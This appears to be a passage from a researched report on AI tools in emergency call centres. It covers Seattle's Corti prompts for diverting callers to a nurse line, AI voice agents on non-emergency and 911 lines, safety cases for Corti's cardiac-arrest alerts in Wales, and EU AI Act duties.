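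There was no control group, so it is impossible to tell from this how many of the extra transfers the prompts caused. The nurse line was less than two years old when the prompts began, and operators may have been using it more as they became familiar with it. Scoggins described a "rapidly rising call load", which would have increased transfers even if operators' habits had stayed the same. If medical calls had risen by 10%, the share of medical calls that operators transferred would have gone up by 20%, not 32%. Managers may also have encouraged operators to use the line when they introduced the prompts.

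Even if the prompts caused the entire rise in transfers, the rise is an improvement only if the extra callers were suitable for the nurse line. A Corti spokesperson said the increase was in line with the department's protocols, which suggests that operators did not start transferring callers whom the protocols exclude. But this does not show how the extra callers fared, and a caller who meets the written criteria can still turn out to be seriously ill.

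The department's stated aim was consistency. Operators had been using the nurse line at different rates, and Sayre hoped the prompts would bring those rates closer together. According to a report of a talk Sayre gave in 2025, they did not.

Transfers can easily rise without becoming more consistent between operators. Suppose one operator transfers 4% of medical calls and another 12%. If each makes a third more transfers because of the prompts, the rates become about 5% and 16%, and the gap widens from 8 points to 11. To narrow the gap, the prompts would have to increase transfers mainly among operators who seldom use the nurse line, who may also trust it least. Prompts that only encourage transfers also give operators who already transfer the most calls no reason to cut back.

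Sayre nevertheless told the same audience that "we have now validated that this AI system can work" and that the next step was to turn it on for more serious calls. The software evidently ran on live calls and operators made more transfers afterwards, but it had missed its main aim and the department had no outcome data. The risk of extending it depends on what Sayre meant. Prompting operators to divert sicker callers would make every mistake more harmful, whereas alerting them to signs of serious illness would be closer to what Corti's software did in Copenhagen.

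### Who knew about the prompts

The fire department confirmed the prompts in late May 2026, two months after The Seattle Times started asking. It had not told callers that AI was listening or posted a notice on its website. It was paying Corti about $260,000 a year but could not give a detailed account of the spending.

Constantin (2026) wrote in the headline of *Seattle has been using AI to listen to every 911 medical call* that "Nobody was told." Callers weren't told, but people in the industry had heard a good deal. Corti's 2024 news release mentioned real-time prompting. A trade-show listing, IWCE's *AI-Assisted 911 Call Diversion*, advertises a talk that March by a Corti manager about helping short-staffed operators choose between an ambulance and a nurse line. In 2025 the department demonstrated Corti's technology to visitors from the Coast Guard, Dallas, Alaska and Taiwan.

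The city's own records were less informative. The Urbanist described a list of AI pilots that showed the fire department's test of Corti as completed and as analysing non-emergency calls. Seattle IT's *Artificial Intelligence Usage Report* (2026), sent to the council in April 2026, includes a summary of public-safety projects that lists Corti under the police department, as a pilot to improve dispatch decisions "for non-emergency calls". That wording is defensible in one sense, because the prompts are meant to pick out callers who don't need an emergency response. But the software has to listen to everyone who rings 911 with a medical problem to find those callers, and a councillor who relied on the summary would not have known that.

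Seattle also has a surveillance ordinance, which requires the city to review technologies that observe or analyse people in ways likely to raise concerns about social justice. The city has not reviewed the AI under this ordinance. Jevan Hutson, a privacy lawyer at the University of Washington, told Beekman that it was hard to see how the department could avoid a review. The city's handling of older software supports his view. In *Surveillance Technology Usage Review* (Garcia, 2022), the city auditor's office examined the department's ordinary dispatch system, which recommends vehicles based on the reported problem and the location. Software that also analyses how the caller speaks seems at least as strong a candidate for review.

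The department has since been more open about another Corti product. Seattle Fire Department's *2026 Privacy Impact Assessment* (2026) covers an app that transcribes conversations between patients and ambulance crews so crews can check their notes. Crews tell patients about the app before switching it on and leave it off if a patient objects. Corti does not train its AI on what the app records.

A 911 operator could hardly ask for consent while a caller is describing a collapse. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, also pointed out that people in an emergency have no alternative to calling 911, so a right to refuse would mean little unless the operator could turn the software off. It would be easier to tell people about the software. The department could publish a notice, and operators could tell callers when transferring them that software had suggested it. Calo argued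 that someone wrongly sent out of the 911 system has a right to know how it happened, which would also require the department to record each prompt.

### Questions from the City Council

Fire department officials appeared before the council's public safety committee on 8 September 2026. Scoggins's main defence was that the department has a limited number of vehicles, and sending minor cases elsewhere keeps more of them free for people in danger. Operators also make the final decision. Corti likewise describes its role as supporting trained operators who follow the department's protocols.

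The capacity argument is a good one for having a nurse line but a weaker one for the prompts, because the city does not know how many ambulance journeys the prompts save. On the rough figures above, about 700 of the 1,800 extra transfers a year, or two a day, would have avoided an ambulance, and some of those patients went to hospital by car.

Councillor Rob Saka welcomed the fact that humans remain in charge. How much this protects callers depends on whether operators can recognise a bad prompt. They have an advantage over the dispatchers in the Swedish trial because they talk to the caller themselves. But Scoggins acknowledges in KIRO 7's *‘Humans must be in the loop’* (2026) that the department does not keep tracking the calls. An operator who wrongly accepts a prompt may therefore never find out and learn from the mistake, and the city cannot calculate what share of prompted calls were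 suitable for a nurse.

The committee's chair, Bob Kettle, was more concerned about the ambulances than the AI. In Beekman's *Seattle officials question FD over ambulance contractor, AI-assisted 911 triage*, Kettle called better oversight of ambulances ordered through the nurse line "the main to-do item" and said he wanted the city to track waits for them and consider time standards. Scoggins replied that AMR would have to agree to any change before its contract expires, and that the department had not yet asked.

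Kettle seems right to prioritize tracking the waits. Doing so would help protect everyone sent to the nurse line, including the roughly three-quarters whom operators would probably have transferred without prompts. It would also provide some of the data needed to judge the prompts.

### The 2019 equity memo

In a further article in November 2026, The Seattle Times reported that a city technology officer had warned the fire department in 2019, before it used AI on live calls, that experimenting with AI on medical calls posed equity risks (*Internal report raised concerns about AI use on Seattle 911 calls*, 2026, reprinted in The Daily Chronicle). The officer knew of research in which AI had repeated or worsened bias by race and gender. The recommendations, which included a plan to share details with the public, apparently led to almost nothing.

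The memo came more than four years before the prompts, so the officer could not have assessed them. In 2019 the department had just signed an agreement to share call data with Corti, whose software was supposed to learn from real calls and listen for intonation, among other things. The warning became more important once the software could influence who got an ambulance, and the department had years to act on it before then.

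EMS1's *Tech officer* (2026) lists accents, disabilities and race among the memo's concerns. Bias could easily enter through speech. A caller whose words the software transcribes badly may seem to have reported fewer symptoms, and someone who always speaks slowly or flatly because of a disability may sound calm. Some of the cardiac arrests that Corti's Copenhagen model missed involved a language barrier, which gives some support to the concern about language. An operator who understands the caller can correct the software, but some operators may also find the accent difficult.

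None of this shows that Seattle's prompts are biased. To test for bias, researchers would need to compare how often a prompt appeared for different groups of callers when the patient turned out to be seriously ill. Equal prompt rates across all calls would not rule out bias, because some groups may call more often about minor problems.

In response to the memo, experts called on the city to suspend the prompts until it completes a public evaluation. Suspending them would end any harm they are causing, and the city would lose little if they save only a couple of ambulance journeys a day. Waits on the nurse line would not change.

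Officials told the council in September that the University of Washington was studying how well the programme works, but gave no details, and the university had published no results by the time of the November articles. Sayre is listed as a professor of emergency medicine at the same university in the programme for a Canadian symposium, CanSAVE (2025). That is a reason to ask who is running the study, but it does not settle whether the study is independent. Calo also works there, as does Franziska Roesner, a computer scientist who told Beekman it was not clear whether the AI was a good or bad thing.

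### A randomised trial in Washington, DC

Washington, DC, tested its nurse line much more rigorously, though without any AI. The Lab @ DC's *911 Nurse Triage Line substantially reduces unnecessary ambulance dispatches* (2022) reports a trial of 6,053 calls between April 2018 and March 2019. The call-taker first assessed each caller as usual. If the call was eligible for the nurse line, the computer chose at random whether to offer the call-taker only the normal emergency response (3,023 calls) or also a transfer to a nurse (3,030 calls).

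| Outcome | Normal response only | Nurse also available |
|---|---|---|
| City sent an ambulance | 97% | 56% |
| Ambulance took the patient to an emergency department | 73% | 45% |
| Emergency department treated a non-emergency problem within 24 hours (Medicaid patients) | 30% | 25% |
| Patient saw a primary care doctor within 24 hours (Medicaid patients) | 2.5% | 8.2% |

The last two rows cover only the 51% of patients insured by Medicaid, the public programme for people on low incomes, because the researchers could follow their later care.

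The nurse option prevented about 1,240 ambulance dispatches over the year. The comparison includes everyone for whom the computer offered a nurse, whether or not they spoke to one, so the effect on callers who did was probably larger. The effects on where people got care were smaller and had faded after six months. Ambulance transports fell by 28 points, but emergency treatment for minor problems fell by only 5 points among Medicaid patients. Some people may have reached the emergency department another way.

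These results are good evidence that a nurse line can free ambulances, but much weaker evidence about rare harms, which matter most after a case like Hogan's. Even if no patient in the nurse group had come to serious harm, a trial of that size could not have ruled out a rate of about one in 1,000. At that rate, Seattle's 7,400 transfers a year would seriously harm about seven people.

Seattle's line also has weaker safeguards than DC's. DC now requires a nurse inside the 911 centre and requires the two computer systems to share information, and it keeps its usual standards for ambulances. A nurse in Texas whom patients cannot ring back directly may not achieve the same results as DC's.

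The trial also does not show whether AI prompts would help, because it measured the average effect of offering a nurse to callers whom staff had already found eligible. A prompt changes what happens only when the operator would not otherwise have transferred the call. The callers affected are probably less clearly suitable for a nurse than those whom operators transfer without a prompt, so they may benefit less and be harmed more often. The Copenhagen alerts raised the same problem.

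Seattle could test the effect of the prompts with a trial like DC's. The software already controls when prompts appear, so it could hide a random half of them, as Corti's software did in Copenhagen. Based on Corti's figure of 149,000 calls a year, operators transferred about 3.8% of calls before the 32% rise and about 5% in 2024. A standard calculation suggests that about 9,000 calls, just over three weeks' worth, would be enough to detect a difference that large. Finding out whether the extra transfers harmed anyone would take far longer, and the city would first have to start recording when ambulances arrive.

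## Voice agents and the transfer of calls to a human

Seattle's operators talk to every caller before deciding whether to follow a prompt, whereas a voice agent handles the start of the call alone and a human joins only if the software transfers it. American centres have mostly put voice agents on non-emergency lines, but people sometimes ring those lines with emergencies. Agency records give a fair idea of how much routine work the voice agents take from operators, but almost no information about how many emergencies they fail to transfer.

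### From greeting to outcome

A typical call has four steps:

1. The agent answers at once and invites the caller to explain the problem. In Volusia County, Florida, it opens with "My name is Ava. How can I help you today?", according to Police1's *Fla. sheriff's office cuts down dispatcher OT by automating non-emergency calls*.
2. It matches the caller's words to one of the requests it can handle, such as a noise complaint, a power cut or a question about a gun licence.
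3. It asks the questions the centre has chosen for that request. If someone in La Crosse County, Wisconsin, wants to pay a parking ticket, it asks where they got the ticket, Police1 reports.
4. It answers the caller's question, texts a link, connects the caller to another department, files a report for staff or transfers the call to an operator.

Callers in many counties speak to the same software, Ava, made by the Seattle company Aurelian. Each centre adapts it to local calls. Snohomish County, north of Seattle, gave Aurelian 1,000 recent non-emergency calls to analyse. *Use of AI for Non Emergency Call Diversion in PSAPs*, published on the US government's 911 website, describes a centre that built its own system and collected callers' phrases for 30 days before designing the responses. Such samples contain many noise complaints but few emergencies. If 1% of Snohomish's 1,000 calls were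 emergencies, Aurelian had only ten emergency calls to learn from.

### What triggers a transfer

The simplest trigger for a transfer is a danger word. Hoodline's *AI Takes the Call as Waukesha and La Crosse Offload 911 Chatter* (2026) gives "injury", "weapons" and "crash" as examples of words that make Ava transfer a call immediately. A word list can send routine calls to an operator, such as a request for a copy of last month's crash report. It can also miss emergencies, since a caller who says "my husband won't wake up" has used none of those three words.

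Callers can also ask for a person. In Salem, Oregon, Ava transfers anyone who says "dispatcher" three times, as well as any call where it detects a gunshot in the background (Norcross, 2026, *Have a non-emergency?*). Brian Carrara, an assistant fire chief there, told Norcross he thinks Ava can also pick up anxiety in a caller's voice, but he gave no test results.

Westcomm, a regional dispatch centre in Massachusetts, uses a voice agent from Prepared. The minutes of an April meeting list four triggers for transferring a call to a human: an emergency, a frustrated caller, a request for a person, and repeated misunderstandings (Westcomm, 2026). The last trigger is a test of low confidence, so it works only when the software detects that it has misunderstood. It would not catch a stroke that the agent classified with high confidence as a request for a welfare check.

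Neither the Westcomm minutes nor Snohomish's announcement includes a rule for silent calls, though a caller may be unable or afraid to speak. TechSpot quoted an online commenter who asked what would happen if someone had to be discreet and pretended to order a pizza. A cautious rule would transfer any call the agent cannot interpret to a human, including a silent one.

A foreign language, by contrast, is usually a reason for the agent to keep the call. Ava can speak 35 to 45 languages (centres' accounts vary), so many routine callers no longer need an interpreter. If the call is an emergency, the operator who takes it over will probably still need one.

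A transfer also has to go to the right queue. In November 2024, SNO911's *Aurelian Primer* (2024) told Snohomish County's police and fire agencies that suspected emergencies would go to the emergency queue, while callers who asked for a person would go to the non-emergency queue, where they might still have to wait. This is a weakness, because asking for a person is the obvious thing for callers to do when the software has failed to recognise an emergency.

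### What the operator receives

Snohomish's agent sends staff a digital "card" with the details it has collected and a full transcript. Staff can move these into the dispatch software, where the first line reads "Generated by Aurelian", so ambulance crews and police officers know where the information came from. In Clark County, Washington, the details arrive with the transferred call so the caller does not have to repeat everything, according to CRESA's *Meet AVA*. Westcomm's agent does not connect to the centre's current records system, so staff will have to copy transcripts by hand.

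After the transfer, the operator hears the caller live but has missed the first part of the conversation. A transcript can supply the words but not the tone of voice or the sound of someone gasping nearby. The operator could play back the recording if the software allows it, but the caller would have to wait.

### Two transfer errors

A voice agent can keep an emergency call that it should have transferred to a human, or transfer a routine call that it could have handled. Agencies and vendors usually report the share of calls the agent "resolved", "handled" or "automated". This share gives some indication of how often the agent transfers routine calls unnecessarily, but not of how often it keeps emergency calls.

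Max Keenan, Aurelian's chief executive, described a good example in McDowell News' *Emergency assistance*. About 600 people rang a non-emergency line within two hours to report a power cut, and one of them needed help with a lifesaving device. (This account comes only from the vendor.) Three agents might have handled those calls as follows:

| | Calls resolved | Emergency reached a human? |
|---|---|---|
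| Agent A keeps every call | 600 (100%) | No |
| Agent B transfers only the emergency | 599 (99.8%) | Yes |
| Agent C transfers the emergency and 179 routine calls | 420 (70%) | Yes |

The most dangerous agent has the highest resolved rate. Agent C wastes some of the operators' time, but without the software they would have answered all 600 calls.

A needless transfer takes a minute or two of an operator's time, but failing to transfer an emergency could lead to a death. By the same threshold rule that applies to alerts, if failing to transfer an emergency does 200 times as much harm as a needless transfer, the agent should transfer any call with more than about a 0.5% chance of being an emergency. A target for calls resolved creates pressure to transfer fewer calls. Salem wanted its agent to handle at least 40% of calls, and after a month it was handling 60.7%. Carrara called this "great",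 but the figure doesn't show whether any of those calls were emergencies.

A centre could estimate how many emergencies its agent fails to transfer by having staff listen to a random sample of the calls the agent did not transfer. If they found no emergencies in 3,000 calls, the centre could be 95% confident that fewer than about one in 1,000 untransferred calls were emergencies. Norcross's test call to the Salem agent, about a stray dog, lasted just under two minutes. At that length, 3,000 recordings would take about 90 hours to hear. Dispatchers in Waukesha County, Wisconsin, already review their agent's calls every week to improve its prompts, so they could add this check.

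### New Orleans: duplicate crash reports

New Orleans is unusual in using a voice agent on 911 itself. Its 911 director, Karl Fasold, said in Audacy's *New Orleans 911 using AI to handle some calls* that each car crash there brings 20 or more calls. These can delay someone calling about a heart attack. In *OPCD responds to article on use of AI* (August 2026), Fasold said the agent answers only when all call-takers are busy and the call comes from within 200 metres of a crash already reported. The agent asks whether the caller is reporting that crash. If so, it assures them that help is being arranged; otherwise, the call goes to a human.

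Fasold estimates that this saves at least two hours of call-taker time a day, according to Government Technology's *New Orleans Is Latest to Answer Nonemergency Calls With AI*. That is at least a quarter of an eight-hour shift, which is useful in an agency about 40% short of full staffing. The headline figure, a 30% reduction in redundant calls, comes only from the vendor's case study, Carbyne's *How New Orleans 911 Achieved a 30% Reduction in Redundant Calls*. Neither account reports how many callers the agent transferred or how long they then waited. The wait matters because the agent answers only when no call-taker is free, so a transferred caller may still have to queue.

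The best-known failure happened during the Bourbon Street terrorist attack, when a driver drove a truck into a crowd. The agent answered the first two 911 calls before routing them to a human, and for about 20 seconds the system classified the attack as a hit-and-run crash. A human might have made the same mistake, since a vehicle had hit people. But Fasold has also said that the agent will never take real emergency calls, and no rule based on location can guarantee that, because the agent has to answer a call before anyone can know what it is about.

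Government Technology's account also does not explain how the first two calls could have met the second condition. Either there was already a crash on record nearby, or the agent was working under a broader rule at the time.

A caller may truthfully answer the agent's question by saying they are reporting the known crash, then get no chance to add that the car is now on fire. The McDowell News article describes a better version, which would also ask whether the caller knows anything the emergency services need to know.

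### Westcomm: 18 calls in 90 minutes

Westcomm's first live test lasted about an hour and a half and covered 18 calls, according to its minutes for May 2026. Roughly half came from local police officers and firefighters who had not used their bypass number. They had full conversations with the agent without realising that it was not human. Westcomm planned to recognise their phone numbers and send their calls directly to an operator.

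This fault suggests that callers' requests for a person may not be a reliable safeguard. If police officers who deal with the centre regularly did not notice that they were talking to software, members of the public may not notice either, and callers who think they are already talking to an operator have no reason to ask for one.

The test was much too small to measure missed emergencies. Even if the agent had handled all 18 calls correctly, its true error rate could have been as high as 15%. The minutes don't include transfer times or figures for calls resolved or transferred. Westcomm planned a second test for June. In late August, Firehouse's *Massachusetts 9-1-1 Center to Begin Using AI for Non-Emergency Calls* (2026) reported that a phased rollout was about to begin.

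### Snohomish: a year of calls

Snohomish County has the most informative records. Its agent started in November 2024, after non-emergency calls rose by 91% in five years and callers were waiting a long time on hold. SNO911's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) gives the counts for the last year before the agent was in full use and the first year after. The final row of the table is calculated from these counts.

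| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency calls | 489,604 | 484,642 |
| Non-emergency calls | 191,839 | 74,540 |
| Calls listed under Aurelian's AI | 10,960 | 87,553 |
| Emergency calls answered within 20 seconds | 98.1% | 98.2% |
| Emergency calls as a share of all calls in the first two rows | 72% | 87% |

The report does not define the second and third rows, but they probably separate the non-emergency calls that staff answered from those that the agent kept. A figure from the vendor alone supports this. Aurelian told KIRO 7 that the agent had answered 50,000 calls in four months, or 12,500 a month. That is close to the two rows' combined 2025 figure of about 13,500 a month and well above the AI row's 7,300.

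On this reading, the agent kept 54% of non-emergency calls in 2025, well below the more than 70% it achieved in early tests. The number reaching staff fell by 61%, or about 320 calls a day, which is close to the cut of "up to 70% or more" mentioned on SNO911's website.

The agent accounts for only part of the fall, because the two non-emergency rows add up to 20% fewer calls in 2025 than in 2024. Some people may previously have hung up while on hold and rung again, which would have inflated the 2024 count. Others may now hang up when they hear a machine, and if the centre does not count those calls, it may be overlooking people who still need help.

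The centre answered emergency calls no faster over the year as a whole. In each of the first four months of 2025, it answered a larger share within 20 seconds than in the same month of 2024, but in seven of the last eight months it answered a smaller share. There was little room for improvement, since 98% of calls were already answered in time. The annual report gives no hold times for non-emergency callers, who were the main reason for buying the software.

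A severe storm tested the agent as soon as it started. According to FOX 13 Seattle's *Snohomish County 911 among the first in the nation to use AI*, the non-emergency line received about 2,500 calls in 48 hours. The agent texted information about utilities to 400 callers and transferred 149 calls (6%) as possible emergencies. One came from a woman whose husband, who had a health condition, was trapped in a chair lift between floors. Without the agent, her call might have waited in the non-emergency queue. The figures do not show how many of the 149 calls were real emergencies, or whether any of the calls the agent kept were.

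Snohomish asks police, fire and ambulance crews to email the centre if they find anything unexpected on a call the agent handled. These emails could reveal an emergency that the agent had filed as routine, but only if a crew went to the scene. No crew would go if the agent had only texted the caller a link.

### Kitsap: a new line

Kitsap County, across Puget Sound from Seattle, started using Ava in May 2026. Bainbridge Island Review's *Kitsap 911 adds AI non-emergency line* (2026) explains that the county's 278,000 residents used to call 911 for everything, including noise complaints. They now have a separate non-emergency number, which Ava answers. The article repeats Aurelian's claim that it automates an average of 70% of non-emergency calls across its customers, but the figure comes only from the vendor, and the launch coverage gives no results for Kitsap.

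In an example from KIRO 7, a caller reports following a drunk driver. The software labels the conversation a potential emergency and tells the caller to stay on the line for a dispatcher or hang up and dial 911.

The same software could make emergency callers safer in Snohomish and less safe in Kitsap. In Snohomish, someone who rang the non-emergency line by mistake used to wait on hold, so a quick transfer is an improvement. In Kitsap, a similar caller would have rung 911 and reached an operator directly, but may now ring the new line and have to rely on the software to recognise the emergency. The new line may still be worthwhile if it shortens waits on 911, but Kitsap needs to measure both effects.

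### Limits and changes of plan

None of these four agencies has announced that it stopped using its voice agent, though an agency would have little reason to publicise a failed pilot. Some have limited what their agents do. OPCD's *Orleans Parish Communication District to be the First to Implement Carbyne's New* (2023) described a tool for surges of calls about the same incident. Three years later, New Orleans was using it only for car crashes, and Fasold ruled out other 911 calls until the agency could be sure it worked. The agency was also preparing an agent for 311, the city services number, that could give out information but not create service requests.

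SNO911 changed its plans shortly before the launch. In October 2024, it expected the agent to promise callers a follow-up from staff if it could not fully resolve their problem. By November, it planned to have the agent transfer those callers to a dispatcher instead. It had also chosen some types of call for the agent to transfer automatically.

Fairfax County (2025), in Virginia, limited its first test to calls that did not need police, fire or medical help. More than 30% of calls to its non-emergency line in 2024 were simple questions or requests for information. San Diego County uses its agent partly to sort the queue of callers waiting for a human. According to Government Technology, someone reporting a car break-in could move ahead of people asking about gun permits. Because a human still takes the queued calls, the centre has a second chance to catch the agent's mistakes.

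In Richmond, Virginia, the AI handles only 10% to 15% of non-emergency calls by itself and sends another 5% directly to other city agencies, according to Axios, which also found that the AI's responses were inconsistent. Snohomish's 2024 primer reports that Grant County, Washington, automates 75% to 80% of such calls. The lines may carry different kinds of call, and the centres may count a handled call differently, so the difference in rates is not a reliable measure of which agent is better.

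### What changes for operators

The clearest measured effect was on the mix of calls that Snohomish operators answered. Emergency calls rose from 72% to 87% of the calls they answered on the two lines, although the number of emergency calls hardly changed. Operators answered fewer easy calls, which made the average call harder but should also have given them more time between emergencies.

Operators answered 18% fewer calls in total on the two lines. If the centre cut the number of operators by 18% to match, each would take about as many calls as before but about 21% more emergency calls. Snohomish said it did not intend to reduce staffing, and its payroll budget rose by 11% in 2025.

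Other reported benefits are less certain. Volusia County reports less overtime for dispatchers. CBS News reports that testing in Anoka County, Minnesota, was already reducing stress, though one dispatcher had been "a little skeptical at first". Neither account compares the centre with a similar one that doesn't use AI. In CRESA's *Directors Report* (2025), Clark County estimated, before it had bought a system, that AI could manage 71% of its non-emergency calls, or about 400 a day.

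The possible harms are also mostly predictions. Routine calls let new operators safely practise confirming addresses and typing while someone talks, and they give experienced operators a rest between distressing calls. An agent that takes most of these calls could slow training and make shifts more tiring, but none of these agencies has published data on either effect.

"Resolved" calls can still create work. When Snohomish's agent files a card, someone has to read it and decide whether to send help. If an important detail is missing, the operator has to call the person back, whereas an operator who had taken the call would have asked for it then.

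Calls that a voice agent has partly handled may be harder in some ways than new ones, because the operator has to read the card while listening and the caller may give a shorter account the second time. Asking again for the address and whether the patient is breathing takes a few seconds and would catch some transcription errors, though it may annoy a caller who expected not to repeat anything.

Callers who asked for a person pose a different risk because their calls reach the operator with no warning attached, and the operator may assume that the software has already ruled out an emergency. A centre could test for this by checking whether operators take longer to recognise emergencies on the non-emergency line than they did before the centre introduced the voice agent.

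## Safety assessments and legal duties

The American centres with voice agents largely decide for themselves how closely to check them. Two groups of researchers have used Corti's cardiac arrest model to try to work out what a proper check of a live alert would involve. European Union law makes some kinds of check compulsory from December 2027. It requires trained people with the power to overrule the software, but does not clearly require a centre to find out whether they were right to overrule it.

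### A safety case for Wales

A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. The nuclear industry was the first to use them, and British railways, petrochemical plants and the military followed. In *Assuring safe artificial intelligence in critical ambulance service response*, Sujan, Thimbleby and Habli (2022) planned one for Corti's alert in the Welsh Ambulance Service. They contrast it with a compliance check, which treats a product as safe if it meets a technical standard. A safety case must identify what could go wrong in the service that will use the product and show how the service will deal with it. Developers and regulators usually have to negotiate what counts as safe enough, so a more modest aim is to be open about the risks that remain.

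Two NHS standards require safety cases, DCB 0129 from makers of health software and DCB 0160 from organisations that use it. PRSB's *Clinical Safety Case Report* (2020) is a finished example, though it covers the information ambulance crews hand over to hospitals and does not involve AI. It includes a hazard log, a scale for rating each hazard's severity and likelihood, and a section on controlling the risks. A named clinical safety officer approved it.

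The Welsh team planned to interview 15 to 20 staff, including operators, paramedics, IT staff and risk managers. The questions covered how alerts would change their work, what training they would need, what would affect their confidence in the tool, and how to investigate an incident involving it. For the safety case, the team would analyse the hazards, turn them into specific requirements for the model and the screen, and test the system on simulated calls. Three of the seven authors worked for Corti.

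The 2022 article is a plan and has no findings. The project's web page, the University of York's *ASsuring Safe artificial Intelligence in ambulance Service 999 Triaging (ASSIST)*, lists the interviews as complete but the safety case only as started. It does not report what staff thought of the alerts.

*Information governance as a socio-technical process* (Rees, Holding and Sujan, 2023) describes a two-year project that spent most of its time learning the rules on using emergency call recordings and negotiating their use. The negotiations alone lasted more than 18 months. Corti needed recordings of Welsh emergency calls to adapt and test its model. The ambulance service already had them, but a voice can identify a person even without a name. Asking callers for consent might have distressed them. The NHS can usually assume that patients agree to share information for their own treatment,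 but safety testing did not seem to count as treatment. Regulators discussed the problem informally but gave no formal advice.

The favoured solution was for Corti's engineers to work on the ambulance service's computers, so that the recordings never left the service. Corti doubted that it could run a separate copy of its system there. Rees and colleagues also saw a risk that this arrangement would shift the burden of proving safety from the developer to the ambulance service. Neither had built a safety case of this kind before. A centre that skips this work can go live much sooner, but it will be relying on accuracy figures from another service's callers.

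### One hazard: a call in Welsh

Sujan and colleagues' plan mentions a hazard involving callers' language, which this paragraph develops further. Corti had trained its system on American and Australian English, Danish and Swedish, and was still testing it on British English. Some callers in Wales speak Welsh, and few of their calls concern cardiac arrests, so there may not be enough recordings to train the model.

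If the model transcribes Welsh badly, it will probably not produce an alert. An operator who does not know the reason may take the missing alert as a sign that the patient is not in cardiac arrest, and ask one fewer question about breathing. Each minute of delay before defibrillation reduces the chance of survival by about 10%.

*To explain or not to explain* (Amann, Vetter and colleagues, 2022), an ethical assessment of the Copenhagen model, proposes as one control that the software should detect when it does not understand a dialect well enough, tell the operator, and make no prediction. The operator would then know not to draw any conclusion from the lack of an alert.

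The software may still fail to notice when a caller switches between Welsh and English. Even if the control works perfectly, the operator has no help from the model. Sujan and colleagues cite evidence that operators miss about a quarter of cardiac arrests. Welsh speakers would therefore get a worse service than English speakers if the alerts help operators, though the Copenhagen trial did not establish that they do.

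If Corti claimed that the model worked in Welsh, the safety case would also need evidence of that. By a standard calculation, estimating a sensitivity of around 85% to within ten percentage points takes about 50 confirmed cardiac arrests. If cardiac arrests were as common among Welsh-language emergency calls as among Copenhagen's calls, that would require about 7,500 calls in Welsh.

### Would a reason help the operator?

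Amann and colleagues, two of whom had initiated the technology and helped run its trial, held four workshops on the Copenhagen model with specialists in medicine, computer science and the social sciences. An earlier assessment had identified the model's lack of explanations as an ethical issue and a possible reason operators had not acted on its alerts.

An explanation could highlight the words in the conversation that most influenced the model. One method, LIME, finds these words by building a simpler model that approximates the original for a single prediction. An operator might see "Suspect cardiac arrest" with the words "snoring" and "won't wake up" beneath it.

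The best argument for highlighting the words that led to an alert is that it would show the operator how much the alert adds. An alert gives little reason to reconsider if the operator has already taken those words into account, but good reason if the model picked up a remark about snoring that the operator had dismissed. The operator could also discount an alert that relied on an irrelevant phrase.

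One argument against it is that LIME's imitation can differ from the original model, so the highlighted words may not be the ones that influenced the original's output. Amann and colleagues also cite experiments in which people were worse at noticing a model's mistakes when they could see how it worked, possibly because they had too much to take in. Even an accurate explanation can mislead. More than a quarter of the false alerts in Copenhagen concerned patients whom callers described as unconscious. Highlighting "unconscious" on those calls might have been accurate, and would have made the false alerts more convincing.

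Delay seems a weaker objection, at least to a short explanation. Reading three words takes about a second, and operators in the trial recognised the cardiac arrest an average of 20 seconds after the alert. A longer explanation would be harder to defend, because the operator has to keep listening while reading it.

Amann and colleagues go further, arguing that a tool that gives no explanation does not really support a decision. The operator can only obey or ignore it, so the decision becomes "algorithm-driven". They suggest that operators would probably serve patients best by following the system in most cases, and that patients might do even better if operators had no part in the decision.

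This overstates the case. An operator who doubts an alert can ask whether the patient is awake and breathing. The answer is evidence about the patient, not only about the model, as an explanation would be. Amann and colleagues themselves describe a protocol that requires this question before the operator decides, although the instruction in the trial report was to send help at once. Following most alerts without asking would also mean acting on many false ones.

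Amann and colleagues make a stronger argument about trials. Operators have to trust a tool during the trial that tests whether it is trustworthy, and the trial fails if they don't. They suggest teaching operators beforehand how the model works and what its accuracy figures mean in practice. But people sometimes follow a tool that gives little explanation, as the Swedish dispatchers did with their coloured marks.

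No experiment has settled this question. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* reports that no empirical study has investigated why Copenhagen's operators apparently disregarded the alerts, and that there is little data on explanations in medical AI generally. The planned Canadian trial will compare explained alerts with no AI at all, so it cannot separate the effect of the explanation from that of the alert.

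To test directly whether explanations help, researchers could randomly show operators alerts with or without highlighted words as an explanation. They could measure how soon operators asked about breathing, and how often they acted on true and false alerts. The explanations would clearly be worth having if they led operators to act on more true alerts but no more false ones. If operators acted on more of both, the explanations might only have made the tool more persuasive.

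### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, bans some AI systems and places its heaviest duties on those it classes as "high-risk". Under point 5(d) of Annex III, this category includes AI intended to evaluate and classify emergency calls, dispatch emergency services or set their priorities. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) have a separate section on point 5(d).

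Live alerts, rankings of waiting patients and diversion prompts all seem to qualify. A voice agent on a non-emergency line is harder to classify, because it is meant to handle routine calls but has to decide which callers have an emergency. The Act exempts some software that only does preparatory work for a human assessment. According to Addleshaw Goddard's *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines*, the Commission wants such exemptions read narrowly, so relying on them would be risky for a centre.

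Software that reviews recorded calls may also be high-risk, even though it doesn't decide who gets an ambulance, because Annex III lists AI that monitors and evaluates workers' performance. Software that scores every call an operator takes fits that description. The Act also bans most AI that infers workers' emotions from biometric data such as their voices, and this ban already applies. A European centre would need to be careful with a feature like the one in Long Beach that flags an operator's improper tone.

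The Act divides responsibility between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it. If an emergency centre bought Corti's alert, Corti would be the provider and the centre the deployer. Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The design must also help them remain aware of automation bias.

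Under Article 26, the centre itself must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" (European Commission, *Article 26*). It must also give those people the support they need, monitor the system, and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on deployers* adds that a centre must report serious incidents. If using the system may put people's health, safety or fundamental rights at risk, the centre must suspend it and inform the provider and the authorities.

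The centre must also tell its staff before it introduces the system, and tell people when the system helps make decisions about them. A public body must also assess the system's effects on fundamental rights. Seattle's prompts have not gone through the city's own surveillance review, but once these duties apply, a European city that wanted similar prompts would be legally required to carry out the rights assessment.

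### When the duties apply

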